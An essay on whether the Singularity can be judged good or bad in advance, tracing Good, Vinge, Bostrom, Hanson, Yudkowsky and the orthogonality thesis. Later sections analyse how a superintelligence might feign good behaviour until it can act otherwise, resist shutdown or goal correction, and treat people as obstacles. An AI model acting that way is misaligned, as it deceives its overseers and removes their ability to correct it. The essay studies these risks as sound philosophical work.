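# Can the Singularity Be Judged Good or Bad in Advance?

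## What the Singularity is and what a verdict in advance would mean

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical transition after which present models of human affairs no longer hold. Most people who write about it expect it to come from technology that produces minds more intelligent than any human's. Some hope it will end disease and poverty, some fear it will end the human race, and many think either could happen. Whether anyone can judge it good or bad in advance is a separate question from whether it will happen, and the answer depends a good deal on what people mean by "Singularity".

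### Three founding statements

The term goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians, John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. In his memoir *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in any form familiar to us. Ulam does not say which of them used the word. In that sentence he does not mention intelligent machines or say whether the transition would be good or bad. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop prizing abstract science: "The interests of humanity may change". The idea that people may come to care about other things therefore appears in the earliest source, next to the idea of the transition.

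The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

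That proviso matters more to a verdict than the rest of the passage. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote Good almost always drop it, along with the paper's opening sentence, where he declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), for example, quotes the passage in *The Singularity* but stops just before the proviso. With both sentences restored, Good's position looks much less comfortable, because he holds that we need the machine in order to survive but that it is safe for us only if it is docile. Good (1959) had been blunter earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that the explosion would lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

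The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous with an essay first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the Singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt roughly at the speed of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still, he argued, would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals. He thought writers of technically careful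 science fiction had been the first to notice, because they felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate.

Vinge considered how good or bad the Singularity could be. Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening, since minds of roughly human ability might be used as components in larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing. At the other extreme, humans would become their own successors, and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. Even in that case, a mind that lives forever has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once great enough, for the person it started as. He also doubted that good and evil would still make sense among such minds.

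### Three claims under one word

In mathematics a singularity is often a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, and Chalmers describes a version of the Singularity that fits this literal sense. Suppose that designers working at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. Because the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, there would have been infinitely many doublings after four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but it leaves room for speed and intelligence far beyond ours. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge explained that he meant a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

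The mathematics matters less than one might think, but it is useful to distinguish exponential growth, in which knowledge remains finite at every date, from growth in which it becomes infinite at a definite date. Anders Sandberg, who surveyed mathematical models of the Singularity, discusses a simple one in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of existing knowledge. A power of exactly 1 produces the first kind of growth, and a power greater than 1 produces the second. Vinge's essay contains no equations, and Sandberg remarks that the feedback it describes could produce either a singularity of the second kind or merely accelerating growth, depending on the exact form chosen.

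In *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), a comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three meanings of "Singularity". This distinction matters most for evaluation. Verticality is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but found it unclear which belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the future proved predictable, one could say either that no Singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom considered this a question about words, but one worth settling so that people do not misunderstand each other.

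Only Unpredictability bears directly on whether a verdict is possible. Fast progress can be progress in medicine or in weapons. Superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual activity, might cure diseases or wipe out the species; Chalmers lists both among the possible results of an explosion. Knowing that fast progress or superintelligence was coming would tell us that the stakes were high, and we could still ask whether the outcome would be good or bad. If Unpredictability holds, we could not answer that question in advance. Bostrom and others disputed in 1998 whether it does hold, but a Singularity as defined at the start does not require it. That definition requires that our present models will fail, which is a weaker claim than that no model could succeed. An economist's model of wages may be useless in a world of copied minds,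 while a biologist can still predict that people in that world will need oxygen.

The question now comes up outside philosophy too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Governments and laboratories that take such statements seriously have to judge the transition while it is supposedly under way. Neither statement establishes that an intelligence explosion has started. Altman spoke of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, and Sandberg's simple model produces plain exponential growth when it has no singularity. Good's loop would need machines that design their own successors, with each generation better at designing than the last, and nobody has yet shown such a loop running without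 people in it.

### What a verdict could be about

"The Singularity would be good" can mean several things, and some disagreements about it are only disagreements about which one is meant.

A verdict in advance may be about the Singularity as a type of event or about one particular course it could take. Similarly, a doctor can't usefully tell a patient whether surgery in general is good, but can assess a particular operation by a particular surgeon. Vinge thought that competition made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, but he also held that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make some courses likelier than others. His practical advice was therefore about particular courses. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and declined to predict whether an intelligence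 explosion would go well or poorly, because intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Being able to affect the outcome is a good reason to work on it, but it doesn't justify having no estimate. A surgeon who can affect how an operation goes still gives the patient odds, and anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs them.

A verdict also depends on what the Singularity is compared with. Good's opening sentence makes the machine look attractive largely because he thought humanity might not survive without it. Vinge thought that if progress in hardware levelled off and no machine ever woke up, people would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. The same Singularity that could be a rescue from Good's alternative could be a reckless gamble if the alternative were Vinge's.

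Then there is the date of the judgement. A judgement in advance (ex ante, in the usual Latin) rests on the evidence available before anyone knows the outcome, and a judgement in hindsight (ex post) is about what in fact happened. The two can part company without anyone having reasoned badly. Ulam recalls that von Neumann, after the Second World War, thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. It did not come. Hindsight shows that the fear was mistaken, but to show that it was unreasonable one would have to go back to what von Neumann knew at the time. (Ulam suspected that he had relied too much on formal game theory, which is a criticism of the right kind.)

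Finally, the verdict depends on whom we count. We could count only people now alive, humanity including its later generations, or every being the change affects. The last group includes posthumans, which are beings descended from humans or their technology whose capacities differ greatly from those of any present human. Someone who counts only people now alive can leave out Vinge's human-like minds shut up in signal processors, but for someone who counts every affected being, those minds could outweigh everything else. Counting more beings could instead make the verdict more favorable, if posthumans flourish in a world where ordinary people have died out.

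### Expected value, and three ways of not knowing

The standard way to judge a risky prospect in advance is to calculate its expected value. One lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability $p$ and a value $v$, multiplies, and adds up:

$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

Suppose a Singularity has only two possible outcomes, and a world without one is valued at zero. In the first outcome, which has a probability of 0.9, machines end disease and poverty, valued at +100. In the second, which has a probability of 0.1, humanity dies out, valued at −1,000. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = 90 − 100 = −10, so the prospect is bad, although it will most likely turn out well. If it does, people may later say that the worriers were wrong. They will be right about the outcome, but on these figures the gamble was still a poor one.

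The figures are invented, but they show how small changes can reverse the answer's sign. If the probability of extinction is 0.08 instead of 0.1, the sum becomes 92 − 80 = +12. The sign changes at a probability of one in eleven, a little over 9 per cent. If the probabilities stay the same but extinction is valued at −800, the answer is +10. A verdict this close to zero would not be worth much, because nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event to within two percentage points, and it is hard to imagine what would settle whether extinction is eight or ten times as bad as the golden age is good.

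That problem arises even in the easy case, where the list of outcomes is complete and every outcome has a number. A situation can fall short of this case in three ways, which need different remedies.

We may know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur. A farmer who sows in April, for example, does not know whether the summer will be wet or dry. Expected value is designed for this kind of uncertainty, and better evidence helps.

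The outcome that occurs may be one that nobody considered. For example, a family might insure its house against fire, flood and burglary, then lose it to an old mine shaft that nobody knew was there. An outcome missing from the list is not assigned a probability, so the sum leaves it out, and refining the numbers for the listed outcomes does not add it.

One may also not know how to value an outcome, even with a full description of it. A woman thinking of entering a convent can memorize the daily timetable and still be unable to tell whether that life would be better for her than her present one, and more facts may not help her. Von Neumann's remark adds to the difficulty, because if humanity's interests change along the way, people judging before and after the change could agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts.

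### Four answers

People who have thought about the Singularity tend towards one of four positions. It might be good by default, turning out well without anyone taking special care, perhaps because greater intelligence brings better aims. It might be bad by default, because most of the aims a superintelligence could have leave no room for us. Whether it is good or bad might depend on how it comes about, which was Good's view in 1959. Or the Singularity might be impossible to classify in advance, because we cannot know the outcomes or the standards for judging them.

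The last two are easy to confuse, since neither yields a plain yes or no. But someone who says "it depends" claims to know what it depends on, as Good did when he pointed to the aims of the machines, and could in principle judge each course separately. Someone who holds that the Singularity cannot be classified denies that we know even what it depends on. Vinge's essay falls between the two. He wrote that small things start avalanches and that we are the ones who can start this one, but that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

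## Whether anything can be known about the world afterwards

To judge the Singularity in advance, one has to know something about the world it would produce. Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future suggests that nobody can. He never set out his reasons as a formal argument, but they come to roughly this:

1. We predict what agents will do by modelling how they think.
2. We cannot model the thinking of minds far above our own.
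3. After the Singularity, such minds will decide most of what happens.
4. So we cannot predict what the world will then be like.
5. We cannot evaluate a world about which we can predict nothing, so we cannot call the Singularity good or bad in advance.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. Some think we could understand greater minds, and some say that prediction doesn't require modelling anyone's thoughts. Others doubt that such minds will take over, or at least that they will do so too quickly for us to judge the change as it happens.

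### Why a greater mind might be opaque

Much of the case for the second step rests on comparisons with animals. Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes one that Vinge liked to use. If someone with a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, his hosts would need only a day or two to explain how everything works, and Vinge thought Twain would love it. Twain lacks only information, but a goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless" because it lacks the capacity to use them. Ordinary technical progress leaves us in Twain's position with respect to the future, and the Singularity would leave us in the goldfish's. In a later interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge used a flatworm and opera to make the comparison.

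Speed alone would not open such a gap. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed could live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed only the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

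In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) argues that a society of increasing intelligence might look more and more like noise from outside. He imagines ordinary people watching a society of software minds that keep getting faster. For a while the watchers can record what happens and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind, until their recording equipment can no longer keep up. The messages themselves would also become unreadable. An efficient society compresses its information by removing patterns, because any pattern left in a message could be used to shorten it further. A perfectly compressed message therefore looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

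Outsiders may be able to predict what a society does to the world around it even if its messages look like noise to them. The traffic between two banks looks like noise to an eavesdropper, who can still predict that salaries will arrive at the end of the month. Hutter himself thinks that some general features are predictable, such as the software minds wanting more computing resources, and that outsiders could still measure coarse physical properties such as heat.

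### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson collected the best-known debate on these questions in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen of the 34 people he invited commented on Vinge's idea, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. The commentators mostly objected to Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge remarked that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's.

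Hanson's own objection was to the goldfish analogy. He argued that a goldfish does not understand us because it seems to have no abstract understanding of anything. People do, and they also have a general language, a science of computation and a good deal of theory about what minds can be like. A group of people can also understand things that no member understands alone. The gap between us and a posthuman might therefore be large but different in kind from the gap between a goldfish and us. Hanson thought our view of the future becomes gradually less certain, as it always has, rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

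He is right that the goldfish analogy isn't enough to support the argument on its own. But someone can understand a mind in general terms and still be unable to predict what it will do. A patient may fully understand a surgeon's explanation of a new operation, for example, but could never have predicted the operation. In Vinge's restatement of Hanson's view, a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels in a general way, "though perhaps slowly". Slow understanding is little use to someone who must judge the Singularity beforehand, especially if only the minds it produces could teach them.

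Hal Finney, a software developer, also questioned the animal comparison. In the post that opens the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he argued that insects probably understand nothing at all, so their failure to understand people proves little. A fairer test is whether their instincts, which amount to a rough model of the world, work around people, and they often do. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, which serves them well because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas and ants have thrived around people. Finney inferred that we might predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

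The inference seems sound, but its use for evaluation depends on which aspects of the world afterwards can be known. A butterfly's instincts prepare it for a child with a net but not for a farmer's decision to plough the meadow, which affects butterflies far more.

Two other objections concerned the effects of believing that the world after the Singularity is unknowable. Bostrom argued that if nobody could tell how present actions would affect that world, nobody would have grounds for preferring one way of bringing about the Singularity to another. Sandberg complained that discussions tended to stop at the remark that nothing about that world can be predicted, much as religious believers may stop at the will of God. Hanson agreed that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many able people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to silence others. The Long Now Foundation,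 which encourages long-term thinking, has described a related effect in which people who treat the coming decades as unknowable start to see haste as a virtue.

These are good reasons for not adopting the belief lightly, but they don't show that it is false. It could be true even if it left us no reason to plan. Bostrom's point does expose a tension in Vinge's position, though. Vinge thought that we could usefully set the initial conditions, which is inconsistent with believing that nothing is predictable.

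Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition, and that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view of superhumanity had become more plausible to him. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human mind. It would sit on top of a vast amount of unconscious processing, as our own awareness does on a smaller scale, and the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge did defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

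The milder claim, that greater minds are merely harder to understand, is a much weaker objection to judging the Singularity in advance. It implies that our predictions about their world will be worse, but not that we can make none. Vinge made predictions himself. He attached to his reply a scenario from 1996 in which posthuman minds merge and divide freely and the losers in a competition go on contributing to the whole. He wrote that such a world would be frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but that it "need not be a cruel world". During the open discussion he also ranked his expectations, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden transition through networks of many small processors, followed by no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software.

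In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but noted that Vinge still liked the word. *Vernor Vinge*, Stewart Brand's summary of a later talk, confirms this, again describing the transformation as so profound that its other side is "unknowable".

### The values in charge

Bostrom's comment also proposed what he called the track hypothesis. He suggested asking what superintelligent beings will want instead of how they will think. Advanced technology would give them great power to make the world match their values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was heading, whatever route it took.

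Bostrom began with the people who will build the first superintelligence or have influence over it. There are only so many values that such people are likely to hold. Each value defines what he called an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the value favours. If pleasure is the dominant value, the attractor is a universe with as much pleasure as possible. Once the world is moving towards an attractor, it will get there, because a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect that any sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He saw nothing incoherent in a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

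On this hypothesis, a person could judge the Singularity one track at a time, and most people could immediately say they would prefer a world full of pleasure to one full of benches. Bostrom conceded that someone who knew the track would still be ignorant of a lot. It might be very hard to work out which physical arrangement contains the most pleasure, and nobody today could imagine what it would be like to live in that world.

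The list of tracks is a weaker part of the hypothesis. Bostrom drew it from values that influential people hold, and he treated an unintended value as the result of a serious mistake. If builders do make such mistakes, the number of tracks is no longer small, because a committee could install very many values by accident besides the few it might choose on purpose, and most of these would never occur to anyone making a list. The hypothesis also assumes that the values settle early and do not change. If several independent groups of superintelligent agents compete, no single value has to prevail, and Bostrom expected economic reasoning to predict only some aspects of their behavior.

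### The result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the 1998 exchange, thought then that the Singularity was good and nearly inevitable. He later used chess to show how someone can know what a superior mind will bring about without knowing its thoughts. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would be able to play just as well. The beginner can still predict with near certainty that the grandmaster will win, and a stronger opponent would make that result easier to predict even though the moves would be harder to guess.

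This answers the first step of the unknowability argument. We sometimes predict agents without modelling their thinking, and we do so more successfully when they are more capable. We rely on knowing what they want and that they are good at getting it.

The second piece of knowledge, the player's goal, is easy to overlook in chess because the rules supply it. If the grandmaster has agreed to let a nervous child win, or the two are playing the variant in which the first to lose all their pieces wins, the same skill produces the opposite result. From skill alone, we can predict that the game will end in a position that suits the grandmaster, but not which position. To predict the world after the Singularity in this way, we would have to know the superintelligence's goal, which no set of rules gives us. Watching its behaviour might help, as a spectator can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game,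 but the behaviour that matters most comes too late for a judgment made in advance. Its earlier behaviour could also mislead us, because a superintelligence that intends to act differently later can still behave as we would want until then.

Knowing the superintelligence's goal may not be enough either. A chess spectator who cares only about one white pawn learns little from hearing that White will win, because White may win by giving the pawn away. People could be in the pawn's position. If the goal is that people should live well, then predicting that the superintelligence will succeed also predicts how people will fare. If the goal is something else, we have to know how pursuing it will affect people along the way, which requires predicting the superintelligence's moves.

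The prediction also works only if one player is much stronger than the other. When two equally strong grandmasters meet, a beginner can't foresee the moves or the winner. A Singularity that produced many evenly matched minds with different aims would be much harder to predict this way than one that produced a single dominant mind.

### If the change comes slowly

After Vinge's retreat, Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that a billion more years of technical effort could produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that this might take a few years. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become enormously faster over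 the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until their total power rivals that of human brains. Hanson answered that even then, present trends would give a doubling about every two years, perhaps too slow for the transition Vinge described.

Timing matters because people can judge a slow change in stages. Vinge agreed that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one. He also told Reason magazine that many people would see the Singularity as the happy outcome of all human striving if it were a thousand years away, but that the chance of its coming within twenty years made it frightening.

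The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that artificial intelligence may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take about as long as such changes usually do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites them for the point that earlier general-purpose technologies needed decades to transform economies. It also lists the obstacles on which the slow view relies, which delay adoption however capable the systems are: regulatory approval, legal liability, the reorganisation of firms and the building of infrastructure. If this view is right, the third step of the unknowability argument fails, because superior minds would not suddenly be deciding most of what happens. People could judge each stage after seeing the results of the previous one, and change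 course if they disliked them, so they would not need a single verdict on the whole transition. The AI researcher Yann LeCun draws a similar conclusion about safety. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports his position, we will first have systems as smart as a cat and then work upwards, adding guardrails as we go.

Defenders of rapid change reply that the past is a poor guide here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives their evidence that adoption is already quick, notably that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a person can try a chatbot in an evening, while a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around one. A better reply is that sufficiently capable systems could remove the obstacles themselves, by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation they enter. Steam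 engines and electric motors could not do this, so the decades they took to spread may tell us little about AI.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly but denies that progress must therefore be smooth. It claims that software agents gain little until their environment allows enough reliable checking of their work, and that past this threshold each gain helps produce the next. The idea is close to Finney's 1998 reply. This is a forecast, and the paper specifies what would count against it. If agents' success on tasks follows a smooth curve with no bend, the paper concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are right and withdraws its claim.

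Another reply accepts that the change will be gradual but denies that this makes it safe to judge as we go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses accounts in which people lose control of society little by little, without a takeover that anyone could date. In one of them, human autonomy goes into a "slow and irrevocable decline" until it passes a tipping point. The paper is critical of these accounts, and they are speculative, but they need not be probable to show that a slow change can be irreversible, even when people have plenty of time to reflect on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers a century of change compressed into a decade, likewise warns that some windows of opportunity close early.

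Judging the singularity in stages works only if change is slow enough for us to assess each stage and the early stages can still be undone afterwards. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi (2025) offers tests that bear on the first condition. He asks whether simple trends still predict what systems can do, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits reduce harm faster than new harm appears, whether energy, data and computing power still limit growth, and whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. In October 2025 he judged that AI's typical effects were predictable, but that its worst possible effects might not be. People can use these tests to recognise when judging in stages is ceasing to work, though the warning might come only after an irreversible step.

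### Whether the predictable features are enough

The claim that nothing about the world after the Singularity can be predicted is hard to defend, and Vinge mostly stopped defending it. The laws of physics will presumably still hold. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Hutter that software minds would want more computing power. If one mind is far more capable than all others, it will probably get what it wants.

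Most of these features, however, belong to the good outcomes as much as to the bad ones. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the world afterwards is good, $B$ the hypothesis that it is bad, and $F$ some feature that we can predict. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the odds of good against bad once we take $F$ into account:

$$\frac{P(G\mid F)}{P(B\mid F)} = \frac{P(F\mid G)}{P(F\mid B)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(B)}$$

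The first fraction on the right determines how much being sure of a feature changes the odds. A superintelligence would have reason to settle other stars whether it was devoted to human flourishing or to park benches. If settlement has a probability of 0.9 in either case, the fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and being sure of settlement leaves the odds unchanged. Now let $F$ be the feature that the dominant mind wants people to live well, and suppose, again with invented figures, that this holds in 80 per cent of the good worlds and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The fraction is then 16, so being sure of $F$ turns even odds into 16 to 1 in favour of good.

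Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance. An outward one would force them to compete for resources with far more capable minds, and Hutter expects that they could only flee, and eventually not even do that. An outward explosion would therefore be bad for bystanders unless the expanding minds cared what happened to them.

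That leaves room for conditional verdicts. We can say in advance, without foreseeing any particular invention, that a Singularity governed by one set of values would be better than one governed by another. An unconditional verdict would also need probabilities for the values themselves, including those that people install by mistake, and none of the arguments so far provides them. Both optimists and pessimists think they can estimate these probabilities, because each side believes that intelligence or the way people build it makes some goals much more likely than others.

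## Arguments that it is good or bad by default

If the values in charge decide how the Singularity turns out, one reason for optimism is that minds greater than ours might choose better values than we have. Yudkowsky argued this in the 1998 exchange, where he asked whether the Singularity was a good thing and answered with a plain yes. His reasoning comes to this:

1. Something is ultimately good, and what that is does not depend on what anyone happens to want.
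2. Superintelligent beings would be better than people at finding out what it is.
3. They would be more likely than people to act on what they found.
4. They would have more power to bring it about.
5. So a world that they run will probably be better than a world that we run.

He did not claim to be certain, since he could not model such beings, but he thought they would correct any mistake. He reasoned that every sound objection to the Singularity would occur to them too, and that they would then reform or shut themselves down. He accepted that they might exterminate people, and wrote that in that case their reasons would convince anyone who rose to their level. By "good" he clearly did not mean good for people now alive. He warned his readers that he would side with the Singularity if it came into conflict with humanity.

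He also named a weak point. If morality is only something that evolution left in us, with no truth behind it, greater minds have nothing to discover, and he could be fatally wrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed from memory how his younger self had argued such doubts away. Let $q$ be the probability that something matters, and let $D$ be the difference that building a superintelligence makes if so. If nothing matters, every outcome is worth zero and building one makes no difference. The expected difference is then

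$$q \times D + (1-q) \times 0 = qD$$

Multiplying $D$ by any probability $q$ above zero leaves its sign unchanged, so he thought he could ignore the case in which nothing matters. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle what does matter, and he concluded that someone should build a mind that could. The arithmetic is correct, but it omits the possibility that things matter to people because of how people are made, and mean nothing to other minds. A superintelligence could then destroy everything people care about without making any error of reasoning. That loss would count in the comparison, so this case can't be ignored.

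Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's contribution and took this as a reason to be careful. He said that advocates of many successful ideologies have presented their cause as both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true. Making both claims lets advocates answer doubts about one by asserting the other, even when neither has much support. Vinge added that sometimes both claims are true.

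The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the term, is known for an argument from past progress that doesn't depend on any claim about moral truth. Technology has always brought dangers as well as benefits, yet few people today would trade their lives for the short, poor and sickly ones most people led two centuries ago. On this view, we should expect the next great advance to be worth its dangers too.

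Some people will dispute that the record is good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that farming now gives tens of billions of animals a miserable life every year, which they think may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Even if only people count, there is reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Part of the progress Kurzweil cites came from people fixing harm that earlier changes had caused, as when they passed laws or dug sewers because factories and cities were making people ill. After an intelligence explosion, people might no longer be able to fix such harm.

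The optimistic view may appeal to people partly because of the word "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite psychological studies in which laypeople associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and a lack of it with dishonesty. People feel warmly about intelligence, so they assume it comes with other good traits. Experts do this too. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may become more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation may depend on human brains and human societies. AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, which does not imply honesty.

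### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky later said he had thought of "should" as a "purely abstract essence of compellingness", and so had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. His third premise rested on this assumption, which he had never noticed making.

In a sequel, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes how he came to notice this. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, which produces intricate designs without foresight. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forces a certain outcome without a mind. He saw that all three restrict the future to a small part of what could have happened, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. An artificial mind of this type would have a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that gives every outcome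 a number. If its builders gave it a different function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, without checking whether that future was worth having.

He then reconsidered his own plans. In 1998 he had advised against giving an AI fixed goals, because the meaning of a goal such as serving humans could change as the machine developed. The machine was to work out its goals by logic, and he expected it to become inert if its reasoning went wrong. He now concluded that this design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, as one would roughly expect of a machine that gathers resources before it has worked out its goals.

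A reader named Roko objected in a comment on the essay that not every mind is an optimisation process of this kind, and offered his own as an example. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings don't work by maximising a utility function. Given this objection, the essay shows only that a very capable mind could be indifferent to everything we value, not that the minds people actually build will be.

### Hume, Kant and the orthogonality thesis

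Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave this idea its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom had made the point informally in 1998 with his example of a superintelligence devoted to park benches. He allows for small exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

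Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis easier to accept, as he shows with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

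Chalmers traces the disagreement to two eighteenth-century philosophers. David Hume held that reason doesn't determine what we value, so a being could want anything, however rational it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and rationality grows with intelligence, Chalmers writes, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion" with it. He leans towards Hume without being certain. He adds that the Kantian view has a drawback, because a superintelligence might reject the values we gave it as irrational, leaving us with less control over what it wants.

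Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, is not enough to avoid this dispute, because it establishes only Yudkowsky's first premise. The superintelligence would still have to discover the moral truths and be moved by them more than by its other desires. Just as a smuggler who knows customs law better than the officers do can use that knowledge to get past them, a machine could know every moral truth and use it only to predict what people will object to.

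A realist can reply that moral truths are special, because nobody can fully understand that cruelty is wrong without being moved to avoid it. Bostrom grants this for the sake of argument and argues that his thesis could still hold. One mind might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand moral truths fully. Another might understand them and be moved by them, but always have a stronger desire for something else. Both minds would fall short of Kant's ideal of reason, but they could still be powerful enough to run the world.

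Even a mind that found the moral truth and obeyed it might not treat humans well. Chalmers notes that if the objective value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, there is a case that replacing humans with machines would be objectively good, though bad for the humans. Yudkowsky accepted this in 1998. People who want the Singularity to be good for humans must also assume that keeping humans is objectively better than replacing them.

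These points show that a good outcome is not guaranteed, but they do not show that a bad one is likely. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it cannot establish how likely any of them is. Bostrom describes ways a superintelligence could end up with goals we understand. Its designers might choose the goal, as his track hypothesis supposed, or it might inherit human motives if someone made it by copying a human brain.

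### Few goals leave room for us

Pessimists therefore have to show that a harmful goal is likely, not just possible. They argue in part that a goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay in existence and to prevent changes to its goals, because it will achieve more of what it now wants if it still exists later and has the same goals. People who try to switch it off or correct it then become obstacles. They also occupy land and use energy that it could put to other purposes. Chalmers concludes that if a superintelligence valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run.

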